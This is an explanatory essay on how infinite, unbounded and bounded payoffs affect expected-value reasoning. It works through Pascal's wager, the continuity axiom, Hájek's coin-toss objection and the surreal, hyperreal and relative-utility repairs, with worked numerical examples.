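# Infinite and Finite Payoffs in Expected-Value Reasoning: When Any Nonzero Chance Wins and When It Does Not

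## How expected value works and what an infinite payoff does to it

Expected value is the standard measure of how good an uncertain option is. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's value times its probability. Economists and philosophers use expected value, or the closely related expected utility, to compare options in fields as different as insurance, medicine and flood protection.

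Expected-value reasoning gives ordinary answers when the stakes are ordinary, but it runs into trouble when a possible payoff is infinitely good. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so an option with even a remote chance of such a payoff seems to beat every option without one. A finite payoff, however large, can always be too unlikely to justify a given sacrifice. If there is also a limit to how much any payoff can count, some probabilities are too low to justify that sacrifice no matter how large the payoff is.

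### Value and utility

In decision theory, a prospect is an option together with its possible outcomes and their probabilities. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Hájek and Jackson, gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays the player $10 on heads and costs her $1 on tails. The bet's expected value is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and that of declining is 0, so a player who goes by expected value takes the bet.

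That calculation assumes that a dollar matters equally to the player whether she is rich or poor. Without that assumption, we need to distinguish value, which is how good an outcome is, from utility, which is the number whose expectation an agent maximizes. Utility need not rise in proportion to value.

Suppose a rescue service can save 100 people for certain or take a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a million. If every life has equal value, the gamble has an expected value of 10,000 lives, a hundred times that of the sure rescue. If the service's utility is instead the square root of the number of people saved, saving 100 people has a utility of 10. Saving a million has a utility of 1,000, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of that has an expected utility of 10, so the two options tie. The service still prefers saving more people to saving fewer, but it is less willing to gamble to do so.

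The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations to explain how such numbers are usually assigned. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is asked what chance of Cardiff would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam as good to her as a certain trip to Bangkok. If her answer is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The end points are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, and the scale records only the relative sizes of the gaps between destinations.

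In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions ranks those lotteries by the expectation of some utility function. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries. Their preferences must be transitive, meaning that if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C. Whatever two lotteries have in common must make no difference to the choice between them. The fourth condition, continuity, is the one that infinite payoffs violate. The utilities in the theorem are real numbers, which are all finite, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out, no outcome can have infinite value.

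### Pascal's table

The best-known argument from an infinite payoff is three centuries older than that theorem. Blaise Pascal wrote it in the *Pensées*, an unfinished collection of notes. He argued that people who cannot settle whether God exists should still bet on God, because that bet has the higher expected value. He did not intend this as a proof that God exists. The philosopher Ian Hacking has called the argument "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

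In its modern form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out, the argument rests on a table with one infinite cell and three finite ones:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The infinite cell represents salvation, and the other three can hold any finite numbers. Some commentators would replace f₂ with −∞ because they consider damnation infinitely bad, but Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect, which favours a finite value.

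Besides the table, Pascal needs two premises: that a rational person gives God's existence some positive probability, and that she chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The calculation then takes two rules for handling infinity. Adding any finite number to ∞ leaves ∞, and multiplying ∞ by any positive number leaves ∞. Hence:

Wager for God: (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞

Wager against God: (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃) = a finite number

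The probability p no longer affects the expected value, because p × ∞ is the same whether p is one half or one in a billion. The finite payoffs don't affect it either. Wagering for God still has the higher expectation if f₁, the payoff for a life of pointless sacrifice, is minus a million and f₃, the payoff for a life of pleasure when God does not exist, is plus a million.

Pascal reached this result in stages. He first treated God's existence as an even bet and argued that a gambler should stake one life on an even chance of winning three. An eternity of happiness is a better prize than three lives, so the gambler should certainly stake a life on an even chance of that. Pascal then saw that an infinite prize would justify the bet at any chance of winning, not only one half, provided the chances of losing were finite in number.

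### The break-even probability

Replace salvation with a finite prize and the probability matters again. Take a gamble that costs c for certain and pays V if it succeeds, with both amounts in units of utility and staying out of the gamble at zero. If the chance of success is p, the gamble has an expected utility of pV − c. It is exactly as good as staying out when pV = c, which gives the break-even probability:

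p = c / V

Above that probability the gamble is worth taking, and below it the gamble is a bad buy.

Pascal stated the same rule in words when he wrote that the ratio of a gambler's certain stake to the uncertain gain should equal the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* puts this into symbols. If a player pays a price f for a chance P of winning W, her net gain from winning is W − f, and Pascal's proportion becomes f / (W − f) = P / (1 − P). This simplifies to f = P × W, so the fair price of a gamble is its expected utility. Dividing both sides by W gives the break-even formula.

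Let the cost be 100. The table below gives the break-even probability for prizes of increasing size, first for an agent whose utility has no upper limit and then for one whose utility stops rising at 10,000.

| Prize, before any cap | Break-even probability, no cap | Break-even probability, utility capped at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
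| 1 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Infinite | 0 | 1% |

Raising the prize from a million to a trillion makes the break-even probability a million times smaller, but no finite prize can make it zero. The cost also matters in every row except the last, so a gamble that costs 200 needs twice the chance of success of one that costs 100. If the prize is infinite, any nonzero chance of success is enough, whatever the finite cost.

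The zero in the last row is the probability above which the gamble is better than staying out. The two are not equally good at any probability, including zero. At exactly zero, the player hands over 100 for nothing, and at any higher probability her expected utility is infinite.

An agent with capped utility can still always prefer a better prize to a worse one. Her utility can keep rising toward 10,000 without reaching it, for example if a prize of value V has utility 10,000 × V / (V + 10,000). Her break-even probability for a prize of a million is then 1.01%, and it stays above 1% however large the prize.

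### Infinite, unbounded and bounded

These figures illustrate three cases that people often run together.

With an infinite payoff, there is a single prize that makes the gamble worth taking at every positive probability, whatever finite amount it costs.

With unbounded utility, every outcome has a finite utility, but there is no upper limit on how large it can be. So for any cost c and positive probability p, there is a finite prize greater than c / p, which makes the gamble worth taking. But any given prize V has a positive break-even probability, c / V, below which it is not worth the cost.

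With bounded utility, no outcome has a utility above some fixed limit B. The break-even probability is therefore at least c / B, and below c / B no prize makes the gamble worth its cost.

An infinite payoff and unbounded utility are easy to confuse because both let gambles with very small probabilities win. With an infinite payoff, the same prize is big enough at every nonzero probability. Unbounded utility guarantees only that for each nonzero probability, some prize is big enough, so someone who uses it to defend a particular long shot still has to show that the prize on offer is big enough.

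Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove the link between unbounded value and small probabilities for agents who maximize expected value. If value has no upper bound, then for any sure payoff and any positive probability p, some finite payoff is worth more than 1/p times the sure one. A gamble with probability p of winning that larger payoff has a higher expected value than the sure payoff, so the gamble is better. If the chance is one in a million, for example, the prize must be worth more than a million times the sure payoff. If value does have an upper bound, there is some good payoff that no other payoff exceeds by more than a certain factor, say a thousand. In that case, no prize with a chance below one in a thousand can beat getting that good payoff for sure.

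The limit in a bounded theory can apply to goodness itself or only to the agent's utility. In the first case, extra years of happy life add almost no goodness beyond some point. In the second, each extra year is as good as the last, but the agent's utility levels off. The rescue service's square root flattens in this way, although it has no ceiling, as a bounded utility function would. The break-even arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the reasons someone might give for the limit are very different.

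A finite prize can achieve much of what Pascal wanted from an infinite one. Hájek and Jackson observe that his argument only had to persuade a finite number of people. Among those who give God's existence a positive probability, someone gives the lowest, and a large enough finite salvation would persuade even that person. If the lowest probability were one in a trillion and wagering meant giving up 100 units of utility, any prize above 100 trillion units would be enough. But that threshold depends on the audience. If someone joined whose probability was one in a quadrillion, the prize would have to be a thousand times larger.

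### The continuity axiom

Continuity is the assumption that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Hájek and Jackson explain it with an imaginary dial that controls the chance of getting A rather than C, with A certain at one end and C certain at the other. As a player slowly turns the dial from A to C, she should pass a setting at which she would be equally happy with B.

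Now let A be salvation, B one dollar and C nothing. If salvation has a finite utility V and a dollar has a utility of 1, the player is indifferent between the gamble and the dollar when the chance of salvation is 1 / V, which may be extremely close to zero. If salvation has infinite utility, no chance of salvation makes her indifferent. She prefers the gamble at every positive chance and the dollar when the chance is zero. This is why the last row of the table has no break-even point.

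The failure matters because the theory assigns a utility to an outcome by finding the lottery that matches it, as with Bangkok. When the top prize is infinite, no lottery matches any finite good. Pascal's table is therefore hard to reconcile with his own rule for choosing, since the usual justification for maximizing expected utility is a set of axioms, and the table's infinite payoff violates one of them.

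Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, adds that an infinite payoff conflicts with a second common axiom, monotonicity, by which a higher chance of the better prize makes a better gamble. When the better prize is infinite, gambles with a high and a low chance of winning it have the same infinite expectation, so the rule of maximizing expected utility no longer ranks one above the other. Jordan grants that a theory made for finite utilities may not fit infinite ones, but he still advises defenders of the wager to give up the infinite prize and argue from a finite one.

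A familiar objection to treating continuity as a requirement of rationality, rather than a mathematical convenience, is that it implies a person should accept some small positive chance of dying for ten dollars. Many people say they would accept none. The standard reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. But Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, notes that people's willingness to take such risks does not show that refusing them would be irrational.

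He also derives the axiom from weak assumptions. Suppose someone wants as much as possible of a smoothly varying quantity, such as lifetime income, and the possible outcomes are ranked from worst to best. The first assumption is that she values each outcome the same as some gamble between its two neighbours. The second is that when the bad outcome of a gamble gets slightly worse, a somewhat higher chance of the good outcome makes up for it. We can then replace the bad outcome with the next one down, raise the chance of the good outcome to compensate, and repeat until we reach the worst outcome. This shows that she is willing to risk the worst outcome for a small improvement. The whole axiom follows if we add a matching assumption about slight improvements to the good outcome.

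This is good evidence for continuity among finite outcomes connected by small differences. It has less force against infinite payoffs, because the step from a finite prize to an infinite one is never small, and a believer in infinite payoffs will deny that any reduction in probability could offset it. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proved that preferences without continuity can still be represented numerically, using an ordered sequence of numbers instead of a single number. Options are compared by the first number in the sequence, and later numbers matter only when all the earlier ones are tied.

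Hájek and Jackson point out that unbounded utility, by contrast, is compatible with continuity. If a gamble pays a finite prize worth V or nothing, it is as good as a sure payoff of 1 when the chance of winning is 1 / V, and this chance approaches zero as the prize grows. Unbounded utility and continuity remain compatible as long as each gamble has a finite expectation.

### Infinite outcomes and infinite expectations

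A gamble can have an infinite expected value even if every outcome is finite. This can happen when there are infinitely many possible outcomes and the prizes grow fast enough to offset their shrinking probabilities, as in the St Petersburg game, where the prize doubles with each toss of a coin. Utility must be unbounded for this to happen, because if every outcome has a utility below 10,000, the expected utility cannot exceed 10,000.

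Such a gamble differs from Pascal's salvation because it always pays a finite amount, whereas salvation, if it has infinite utility, is an infinitely good outcome that a person could actually end up with. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine a player who values money at face value and always prefers an option that is sure to turn out at least as well as another and might turn out better. To her, the gamble is worth more than any finite sum, because a version cut short after enough tosses already has an expectation that high, and the full version never pays less and might pay more. But anything worth more than every finite sum (they suggest true love, among other things) is better than any amount the gamble could pay, and so is worth more than the gamble too, which means that no possible outcome is worth exactly as much to her as the gamble.

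A theory that excludes infinite outcomes can therefore still produce infinite expectations. Continuity also fails in this case, because any positive chance of playing has an infinite expectation, and so no chance of playing is worth exactly one dollar.

### The main views

Defenders of infinite payoffs hold that some outcomes are better than every finite good, so any positive chance of one outweighs all ordinary considerations. Others hold that payoffs are finite but have no upper limit, and accept fanaticism, the thesis that however small the chance of winning, a good enough finite prize makes the gamble better than a sure good. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks this thesis is less troubling than the consequences of denying it. Those who put an upper limit on utility hold that for any given sacrifice, there is a probability below which no prize justifies it. Advocates of small-probability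 discounting instead treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to such gambles and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and of its denial.

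## The view that some payoffs are infinite

The simplest reason to admit infinite payoffs is that any finite value for an endless good life would be too low. Suppose each year of such a life has a value of 1. Whatever finite total someone proposes, the life eventually reaches it and still has endless good years to come.

### The case for infinite payoffs

Pascal called the prize of his wager "an infinity of infinitely happy life". His contemporary Antoine Arnauld wrote that eternity and salvation "cannot be equaled by any temporal advantage" (quoted in Hájek 2003, *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*).

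In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, a modern defense of the wager, Jackson and Rogers (2019) assume that a person can feel only a finite amount of happiness at any one moment, just as she could perhaps eat forever but could not eat an infinite amount at once. On this view, the total happiness is infinite only because it lasts forever.

An economist might object that later years should count for less. If each year counts 1% less than the year before, an endless life worth 1 a year adds up to only 100. But the same discount makes a good year a thousand years from now worth less than a twenty-thousandth of a good year today, which is hard to justify if the person living it will enjoy it just as much.

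Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that people adopt discounting and bounded utility partly to get rid of infinities, but doing so also changes how they rank options in which nothing is infinite. For example, someone with a bounded utility function can no longer hold that an extra happy life adds the same value however many others there are. Ord considers it rash to revise basic values about ordinary cases just because they might break down in infinite ones.

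Excluding infinite payoffs by axiom has a similar drawback. The continuity axiom excludes them, but a person whose preferences violate it has not obviously made a mistake. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, regard choices with infinite payoffs as "no less sensible or well-formed than those involving only finite ones". They describe Theresa, who is 60% confident that Odin is the true god and 40% confident that it is Ra. Each god offers his followers salvation, so she leans toward Odin. No amount of money would persuade her to switch, even though she values every extra dollar as much as the last.

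If salvation had a finite utility n, switching to Ra would lower Theresa's expected utility by 0.2n, and a large enough bribe would make up for it. Someone who rejects infinite utility could reply that she must care less and less about money as the sums grow. But the gap between her two probabilities could be far smaller, say 1/n, and she might still refuse every bribe. All the money in the world would then have to be worth less to her than one unit of utility.

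Infinities come up outside religion too. Ord notes that some mainstream cosmological theories suggest a universe with infinitely many inhabited planets. Even a person who is sure that humanity will eventually die out can have an infinite expected time to extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant h, the expected time to extinction is 1/h years. If she doesn't know h and thinks every rate between zero and some maximum is equally likely, the average of 1/h over those rates is infinite, because 1/h grows so quickly as h approaches zero.

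This suggests that a theory of choice should be able to handle infinite payoffs, which Pascal's own arithmetic cannot do, but it doesn't show that anyone actually faces one.

### The coin-toss objection

Hájek grants all of Pascal's premises: a decision table with an infinite payoff, a positive probability that God exists, and the rule of maximizing expected utility. He then shows that Pascal's conclusion still does not follow.

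Imagine someone who lets a fair coin decide. If it lands heads she wagers for God, and if it lands tails she wagers against. Heads gives her the infinite expectation that Pascal promised, and tails gives her some finite expectation f. The expected utility of tossing the coin is therefore

(½ × ∞) + (½ × f) = ∞

She would get the same by wagering for God outright. Pascal's rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, but two actions are now tied.

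A mixed strategy lets a chance device pick the action. If the payoff is infinite, the device's odds make no difference to the expected value, as long as they are nonzero. A person could wager for God only if a die lands on six, and her expected payoff would still be infinite, since a sixth of infinity is infinity. The same is true if she wagers only if her lottery ticket wins.

She can get the same result without a device. Suppose she decides not to think about religion and goes out for a beer. She may still come to believe in God some day, and if that has any positive probability, going for a beer also has infinite expected utility. The same reasoning applies to practising devil worship. Hájek supports this step with a principle that many philosophers accept, that a rational person gives zero probability only to contradictions. He adds that he does not need the principle, because the coin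 example alone shows that Pascal's argument is invalid. Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff had made the essential points in the 1980s.

One reply is that tossing the coin is pointless, because if it lands tails, she can repeat Pascal's reasoning and conclude that she should wager for God after all. Hájek answers that getting tails has not lowered her expected utility. Whatever she does next still has some chance of ending in a wager for God, so its expected utility is still infinite.

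If every action has the same infinite expectation, maximizing expected utility gives no guidance on any choice, even what to have for lunch. Hájek concludes that something must be wrong with using ∞ this way.

The same problem arises outside religion. Chen and Rubio describe three bets on a fair coin, each of which pays ∞ on heads. On tails, the first pays 10,000, the second pays nothing and the third costs 10,000. Anyone should prefer them in that order, since they differ only in the payoff on tails. Yet all three have the same expected value, ∞.

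So the objection counts against the arithmetic of ∞ more than against the idea of an infinite good. Jackson and Rogers illustrate this with a choice between two equally happy and equally endless heavens. Nobody would be indifferent between a 0.999999 chance of getting into one and a 0.000001 chance of getting into the other, if the alternative in both cases were annihilation.

George Schlesinger's remedy is that when two actions offer the same prize and both have infinite expectations, we should choose the one more likely to win it. Hájek agrees that this would exclude the coin toss but points out that Pascal never stated such a principle. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, adds that the rule looks ad hoc until someone derives it from a general account of preference. Much of the later work on infinite payoffs is an attempt to do that.

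### Hájek's reformulations and his dilemma

To compare the proposals, suppose ticket A has a 9% chance of an endless good life and ticket B has a 1% chance. A losing ticket is worth nothing. The alternative is a guaranteed finite prize worth a million. With ordinary infinity, 0.09 × ∞ and 0.01 × ∞ both equal ∞, so the tickets tie and each beats the million.

Hájek sets two requirements for a repaired version of the wager. The infinite good must still outweigh everything finite, so that B beats the million. A lower chance of the infinite good must also have a lower expectation, so that A beats B. He offers four versions that meet both requirements.

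The version others have developed most replaces ∞ with an infinite number that shrinks when multiplied by a probability. Another version gives every outcome a heavenly score and an earthly score, and compares the earthly scores only when the heavenly scores tie. Ticket A then has an expected heavenly score of 0.09, ticket B 0.01 and the million zero.

Hájek also suggests scoring a life by its average value over all of future time. An endless life worth 1 a year averages 1. A mortal life averages zero, however good it is, because an infinite stretch of nothing follows it. The tickets again score 0.09 and 0.01. He also considers replacing the infinite prize with a large enough finite one. In the ticket example, any prize worth more than 100 million would give B a higher expected value than the sure million.

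Hájek built these versions but argues that none of them would have satisfied Pascal. Pascal thought of salvation as the best possible thing, and wrote that adding one to infinity "adds nothing to it". The symbol ∞ has this property, but half of ∞ is also ∞, so the coin toss has the same expected value as the wager.

The argument therefore faces a dilemma. If probabilities make no difference to the value of salvation, the argument is invalid. If they do make a difference, something else could be more valuable than salvation. For example, if salvation is worth the infinite number ω, there is also a number ω², which is as far above ω as ω is above 1, so salvation is far from the best thing conceivable. Hájek sees no prospect of a value that nothing could exceed but that would still be worth more for certain than on a coin toss.

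He considers the possible reply that human beings can enjoy only so much, and that salvation gives them all the joy they can take in. But then God could have created people with a greater capacity for joy, and by not doing so withheld something far better.

Hájek and Jackson report several replies to the dilemma. Jackson and Rogers would give up the claim that salvation is the best thing possible, because they find it much less plausible than the claim that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is better than a 0.1 chance. Sylvia Wenmackers points out that the existence of a larger number does not imply a matching reward. Similarly, Chen and Rubio argue that we can't infer what rewards are possible from the appearance of ω² on a utility scale, since giving an apple a utility of 1 and salvation ω represents the same preferences as giving the apple ω and salvation ω².

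The dilemma is a problem for someone who wants to keep both Pascal's argument and his theology. It matters much less to someone who only wants to know how to choose when a payoff is infinite, because she need not think that the payoff is the best possible one.

### Many gods and opposed infinities

Denis Diderot raised an older objection in the eighteenth century, that Pascal's table leaves out other gods. If a rival god also offers his followers infinite happiness, wagering on him has an infinite expectation too. Without further considerations, this would produce another tie.

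Matters get worse if the gods punish each other's followers. In an example from Jackson and Rogers, Christianity and Islam each promise their own believers endless happiness and threaten everyone else with endless suffering. Let the probabilities of the two religions be q₁ and q₂. The expected value of believing in Christianity is then

(q₁ × ∞) + (q₂ × −∞) + a finite amount = ∞ − ∞

The expected value of believing in Islam is also ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. If it equalled some quantity x, adding 1 to x would leave it unchanged, because ∞ + 1 = ∞, so x could not be finite. It could not be ∞ or −∞ either, because reversing the sign of ∞ − ∞ gives −∞ + ∞, which is the same sum in a different order, so x would have to equal −x.

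Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober describe a further possibility, in which atheists go to heaven and believers go to hell. If it has a positive probability, all three options in this example have an undefined expectation. Without it, atheism seems to do worst, with an expectation of −∞.

When options are ranked by expected value, an option with any chance of both an infinite gain and an infinite loss can't be compared with any other option. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, counts this among the method's main failures. If Hájek is right that almost any action might lead to almost any religious belief, nearly everything a person can do has this problem.

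Expected-value reasoning gives absurd results in some simple cases. Chen and Rubio compare a gamble with a 90% chance of infinite happiness and a 10% chance of infinite misery to one with the odds reversed. The first is obviously better, but both expected values are undefined, so they can't be used to rank the gambles. As with the coin toss, changing the probabilities doesn't change the result, and a repair has to make them matter again.

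### Bartha's relative utilities

Bartha works with ratios instead of infinite amounts. He compares outcomes relative to a base point, which is an outcome no better than any of the others and is the result if a gamble fails. In the ticket example, the base point is getting nothing.

Suppose a person would give up the sure million for any chance, however small, of an endless good life, even if she would get nothing otherwise. The endless life is then infinitely good relative to the million, as Bartha defines the term. This definition uses only the person's preferences between gambles, so it doesn't require an account of what an infinite quantity of goodness would be.

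If an outcome is as good to her as a 30% chance of a better one, its utility relative to the better one is 0.3. If she prefers every positive chance of the better outcome to the first one, that utility is zero. The million therefore has a utility of zero relative to the endless life, and the endless life has a utility of 1 relative to itself.

Bartha proves that the relative utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the relative utilities of its outcomes, provided that the person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than continuity. His rule is to maximize expected utility relative to the best outcome available:

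Ticket A: (0.09 × 1) + (0.91 × 0) = 0.09

Ticket B: (0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × 0) = 0.01

Sure million: 0

Ticket A is best and is nine times as good as ticket B. Schlesinger's rule now follows from a theory that also covers ordinary choices, where Bartha's rule agrees with maximizing expected utility.

The result depends on the yardstick. Both tickets have a utility of ∞ relative to the million, so they tie again. But every finite outcome has a utility of zero relative to the endless life, so a person choosing between a million and two million has to use one of those two prizes as the yardstick.

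Bartha's method can also compare wagers on rival gods. If two gods offer the same salvation and no punishment, each wager has a relative utility equal to the probability of its god, so it is better to wager on the more probable one. If both gods damn outsiders, damnation becomes the base point, and the more probable god is still the better choice. If one god damns outsiders and the other treats them mildly, a person who would never risk hell should follow the harsh god, even if that god is much less likely to exist.

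Bartha believes that his method also escapes Hájek's dilemma. If a theory gives salvation a number on a scale, one can ask why the number is not higher. Bartha gives salvation only a ratio to other outcomes, and he can hold that nothing is better. But his framework would equally allow a prize infinitely better than salvation, so it is consistent with Pascal's claim that salvation is the best possible thing but does not support it.

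### Surreal numbers

Chen and Rubio keep a single scale of utility but measure it in surreal numbers, a system invented by the mathematician John Conway that contains all the real numbers along with infinite and infinitely small ones.

Conway builds each number from two sets of numbers he has already built. The new number is greater than everything in the left set and less than everything in the right set. Two empty sets give 0. A left set containing only 0 and an empty right set give 1. If the left set contains all the whole numbers, the new number is the infinite number ω when the right set is empty and ω − 1 when the right set contains only ω. There is also a number 1/ω, which is greater than zero but less than every positive real number.

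These infinite numbers follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Half of ω is less than ω, and ω + 1 is more. If an endless good life has a utility of ω, ticket A has an expected utility of 0.09ω and ticket B has 0.01ω. Adding a finite bonus to ticket B cannot make it the better choice. With a million added, B would be worth 0.01ω + 1,000,000, which is still less than 0.09ω. Theresa refuses every bribe for the same reason, since Odin is worth 0.6ω to her and Ra only 0.4ω plus the money.

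Opposed infinities are no longer a problem. The gamble with a 90% chance of infinite happiness and a 10% chance of infinite misery is worth 0.9ω − 0.1ω = 0.8ω. With the odds reversed, it is worth −0.8ω.

Chen and Rubio also prove a surreal version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for a finite set of options, and it includes a form of continuity. If an endless life is worth ω and a dollar is worth 1, no real-number probability of the endless life is exactly as good as the dollar, but a probability of 1/ω is, because 1/ω × ω = 1.

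Allowing such probabilities weakens Pascal's argument. If a person gives God's existence a probability of 1/ω, that probability is positive, but her wager has only a finite expected utility, which is less than that of the million. Hájek mentions that someone might assign such a probability because it is easy to invent infinitely many gods with different demands, and if none is more likely than the others, each might deserve an infinitely small probability. With surreal numbers, an infinite payoff is sure to outweigh every finite one if its probability is an ordinary positive number, such as 1% or one in a trillion. If the probability is infinitely small, the result depends on how small it is compared with the size of the prize. For example, a 1/√ω chance of a prize worth ω is worth √ω, which is still infinite.

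### Ord's infinite sums

Chen and Rubio assign ω to salvation. Ord instead calculates infinite values from their finite parts, using another system of infinite numbers, the hyperreals.

Ord's method can be explained with running totals. An endless life with a value of 1 a year has a running total of 1 after the first year, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. Ord treats the whole list (1, 2, 3, …) as a number and calls it ω. A life twice as good each year gives the list (2, 4, 6, …), which is 2ω. If the first life starts a year late, it is worth ω − 1, which is exactly one year's value less. One list counts as greater than another if it is greater at every point from some date onward.

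In this system, a chance p of an infinite value kω is worth pkω, so ticket A is worth 0.09ω and ticket B 0.01ω. These values follow from the lists of expected running totals. Ticket A's totals are 0.09, 0.18, 0.27 and so on, always nine times ticket B's. The sure million is a million at every date, and ticket B's total passes it after a hundred million years and stays above it.

| Method | Ticket A (9%) | Ticket B (1%) | Sure million |
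|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary infinity | ∞ | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
| Bartha: utility relative to the endless life | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Chen and Rubio: surreal utility | 0.09ω | 0.01ω | 1,000,000 |
| Ord: hyperreal sum | 0.09ω | 0.01ω | 1,000,000 |

Ord uses this result to answer Hájek. A one-in-a-million chance of making Pascal's wager is as good as making the wager itself only if we measure infinite value with ∞. If we use hyperreals instead, the chance is worth a millionth as much as the wager.

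Ord's method also distinguishes between endless futures that would otherwise all be assigned the value ∞. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilization with limited energy could live forever by hibernating for longer and longer periods between spells of activity. It would enjoy infinitely many conscious years, but they would be so spread out that Ord puts their value at around the logarithm of ω, which makes even a 1% chance of constant flourishing worth infinitely more.

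Ord acknowledges gaps in his theory. Some running totals swing back and forth forever. If the yearly values are 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, the total is positive after every odd year and negative after every even year. The sign of the final value then depends on an arbitrary technical choice, and Ord prefers to call it indeterminate. He also has no principled reason for using ω as the unit of infinite value. Since his method adds up finite parts, it cannot assign a value to a single moment of infinite bliss, if such a thing is possible.

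### The angry god

Some choices between options with infinite payoffs can be made without new kinds of numbers. In one example, an angry god sends most people to an endless hell and the rest to heaven. People who kneel to him have a 9% chance of heaven, while people who refuse have a 1% chance. Both options combine a possible infinite gain with a possible infinite loss, so neither has a defined expected value in ordinary arithmetic.

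Kneeling is nevertheless better by stochastic dominance, which Tarsney proposes as a replacement for maximizing expected value. Both options are certain to be at least as good as hell. For any outcome better than hell, up to and including heaven, kneeling gives a 9% chance of doing at least that well and refusing gives 1%. This comparison uses only the order of the outcomes, so it does not matter how good heaven is or how bad hell is. Kneeling also has the higher value in the surreal calculation, at −0.82ω compared with −0.98ω for refusing.

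Now suppose the god also lets people leave and live out an ordinary finite life. Kneeling gives a better chance of heaven and leaving a better chance of avoiding hell, so neither dominates the other. If heaven is worth ω and hell −ω, leaving is better, because any finite life is better than −0.82ω. In Bartha's framework, the better choice depends on whether the person would risk hell for a chance of heaven. He expects that nobody would, and a person who wouldn't should leave. But he also allows for someone who would accept any chance of heaven even if the alternative is hell, and that person should kneel.

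Dominance also doesn't settle the choice between ticket B and the sure million. The ticket gives a higher chance of an endless life, but the million gives a higher chance of getting at least a million. So a person can accept that a 9% chance of an infinite good is better than a 1% chance without accepting that the 1% chance is better than every finite good. The second claim comes from the infinite values and has to be defended separately.

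### A better heaven or a likelier one

Ranking infinite options by their probabilities is straightforward if they offer the same prize. If the prizes differ, the repairs disagree.

Suppose ticket B offers an endless life that is ten times as good each year as the one ticket A offers. By Ord's rule, B is worth 0.01 × 10ω = 0.1ω, which is more than A's 0.09ω. If B's life were only eight times as good, A would be worth more. The size of an infinite prize therefore trades off against its probability, just as it does with finite prizes.

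Now suppose B's prize is infinitely better than A's, with infinite happiness at every moment. Its utility could be the surreal number ω². Ticket B then has the higher expected utility at a 1% chance of winning, and would still have it at one in a trillion. A small chance of the greater infinity outweighs any chance of the lesser one, just as a small chance of an infinite good outweighs any finite good in Pascal's wager.

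Bartha resists this conclusion. He thinks a sensible person would not give up a certain ordinary salvation for a small chance of a superior one if losing meant a mortal life. He suggests that two infinitely good prizes, seen from an earthly base point, are like two distant stars whose relative positions do not appear to change as the Earth moves. He therefore treats the prizes as equally good when weighing gambles and favors the more likely one. He offers this as prudent advice and does not claim that rationality requires it.

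Bartha's advice seems too blunt when applied strictly. It would favour a 9% chance of mild contentment forever over an 8.9% chance of ecstasy forever, although Jackson and Rogers argue convincingly that eternal ecstasy is the better prize. Ord's rule gives the more sensible answer in this case. Bartha's advice is more attractive when one prize is infinitely better than the other, because it stops even a tiny chance of the better prize from automatically winning.

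The most likely god is not always the best bet either. Chen and Rubio consider religions that reward good followers with ω² and bad ones with ω. In their example, a person is 60% confident in Zeus but expects to be a poor follower of his, so she has only a 10% chance of his highest reward. She is 40% confident in Athena and has a 30% chance of Athena's highest reward. Athena is the better bet because the choice depends on the probability of getting the best reward, which is higher with Athena.

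### What is left of Pascal's conclusion

The repairs answer the coin-toss objection. If God exists with probability p and the rest of Pascal's table is right, wagering for God is worth about pω, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worth about half that. The repairs also support the general principle that if several options offer the same infinite prize and otherwise only finite outcomes, the one with the highest chance of the prize is best, whatever their finite gains or losses.

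With them, infinite payoffs still outweigh finite ones. A one-in-a-trillion chance of an endless good life is worth a trillionth of ω, which is more than any finite amount. So Pascal's reasoning holds when one option has such a chance and the other has none.

But if Hájek is right that a person who goes out for a beer might still end up believing in God, almost every option has some chance of the infinite payoff, and we have to ask which has the highest chance. That depends on the evidence for each religion and on whether any god rewards people for something other than belief.

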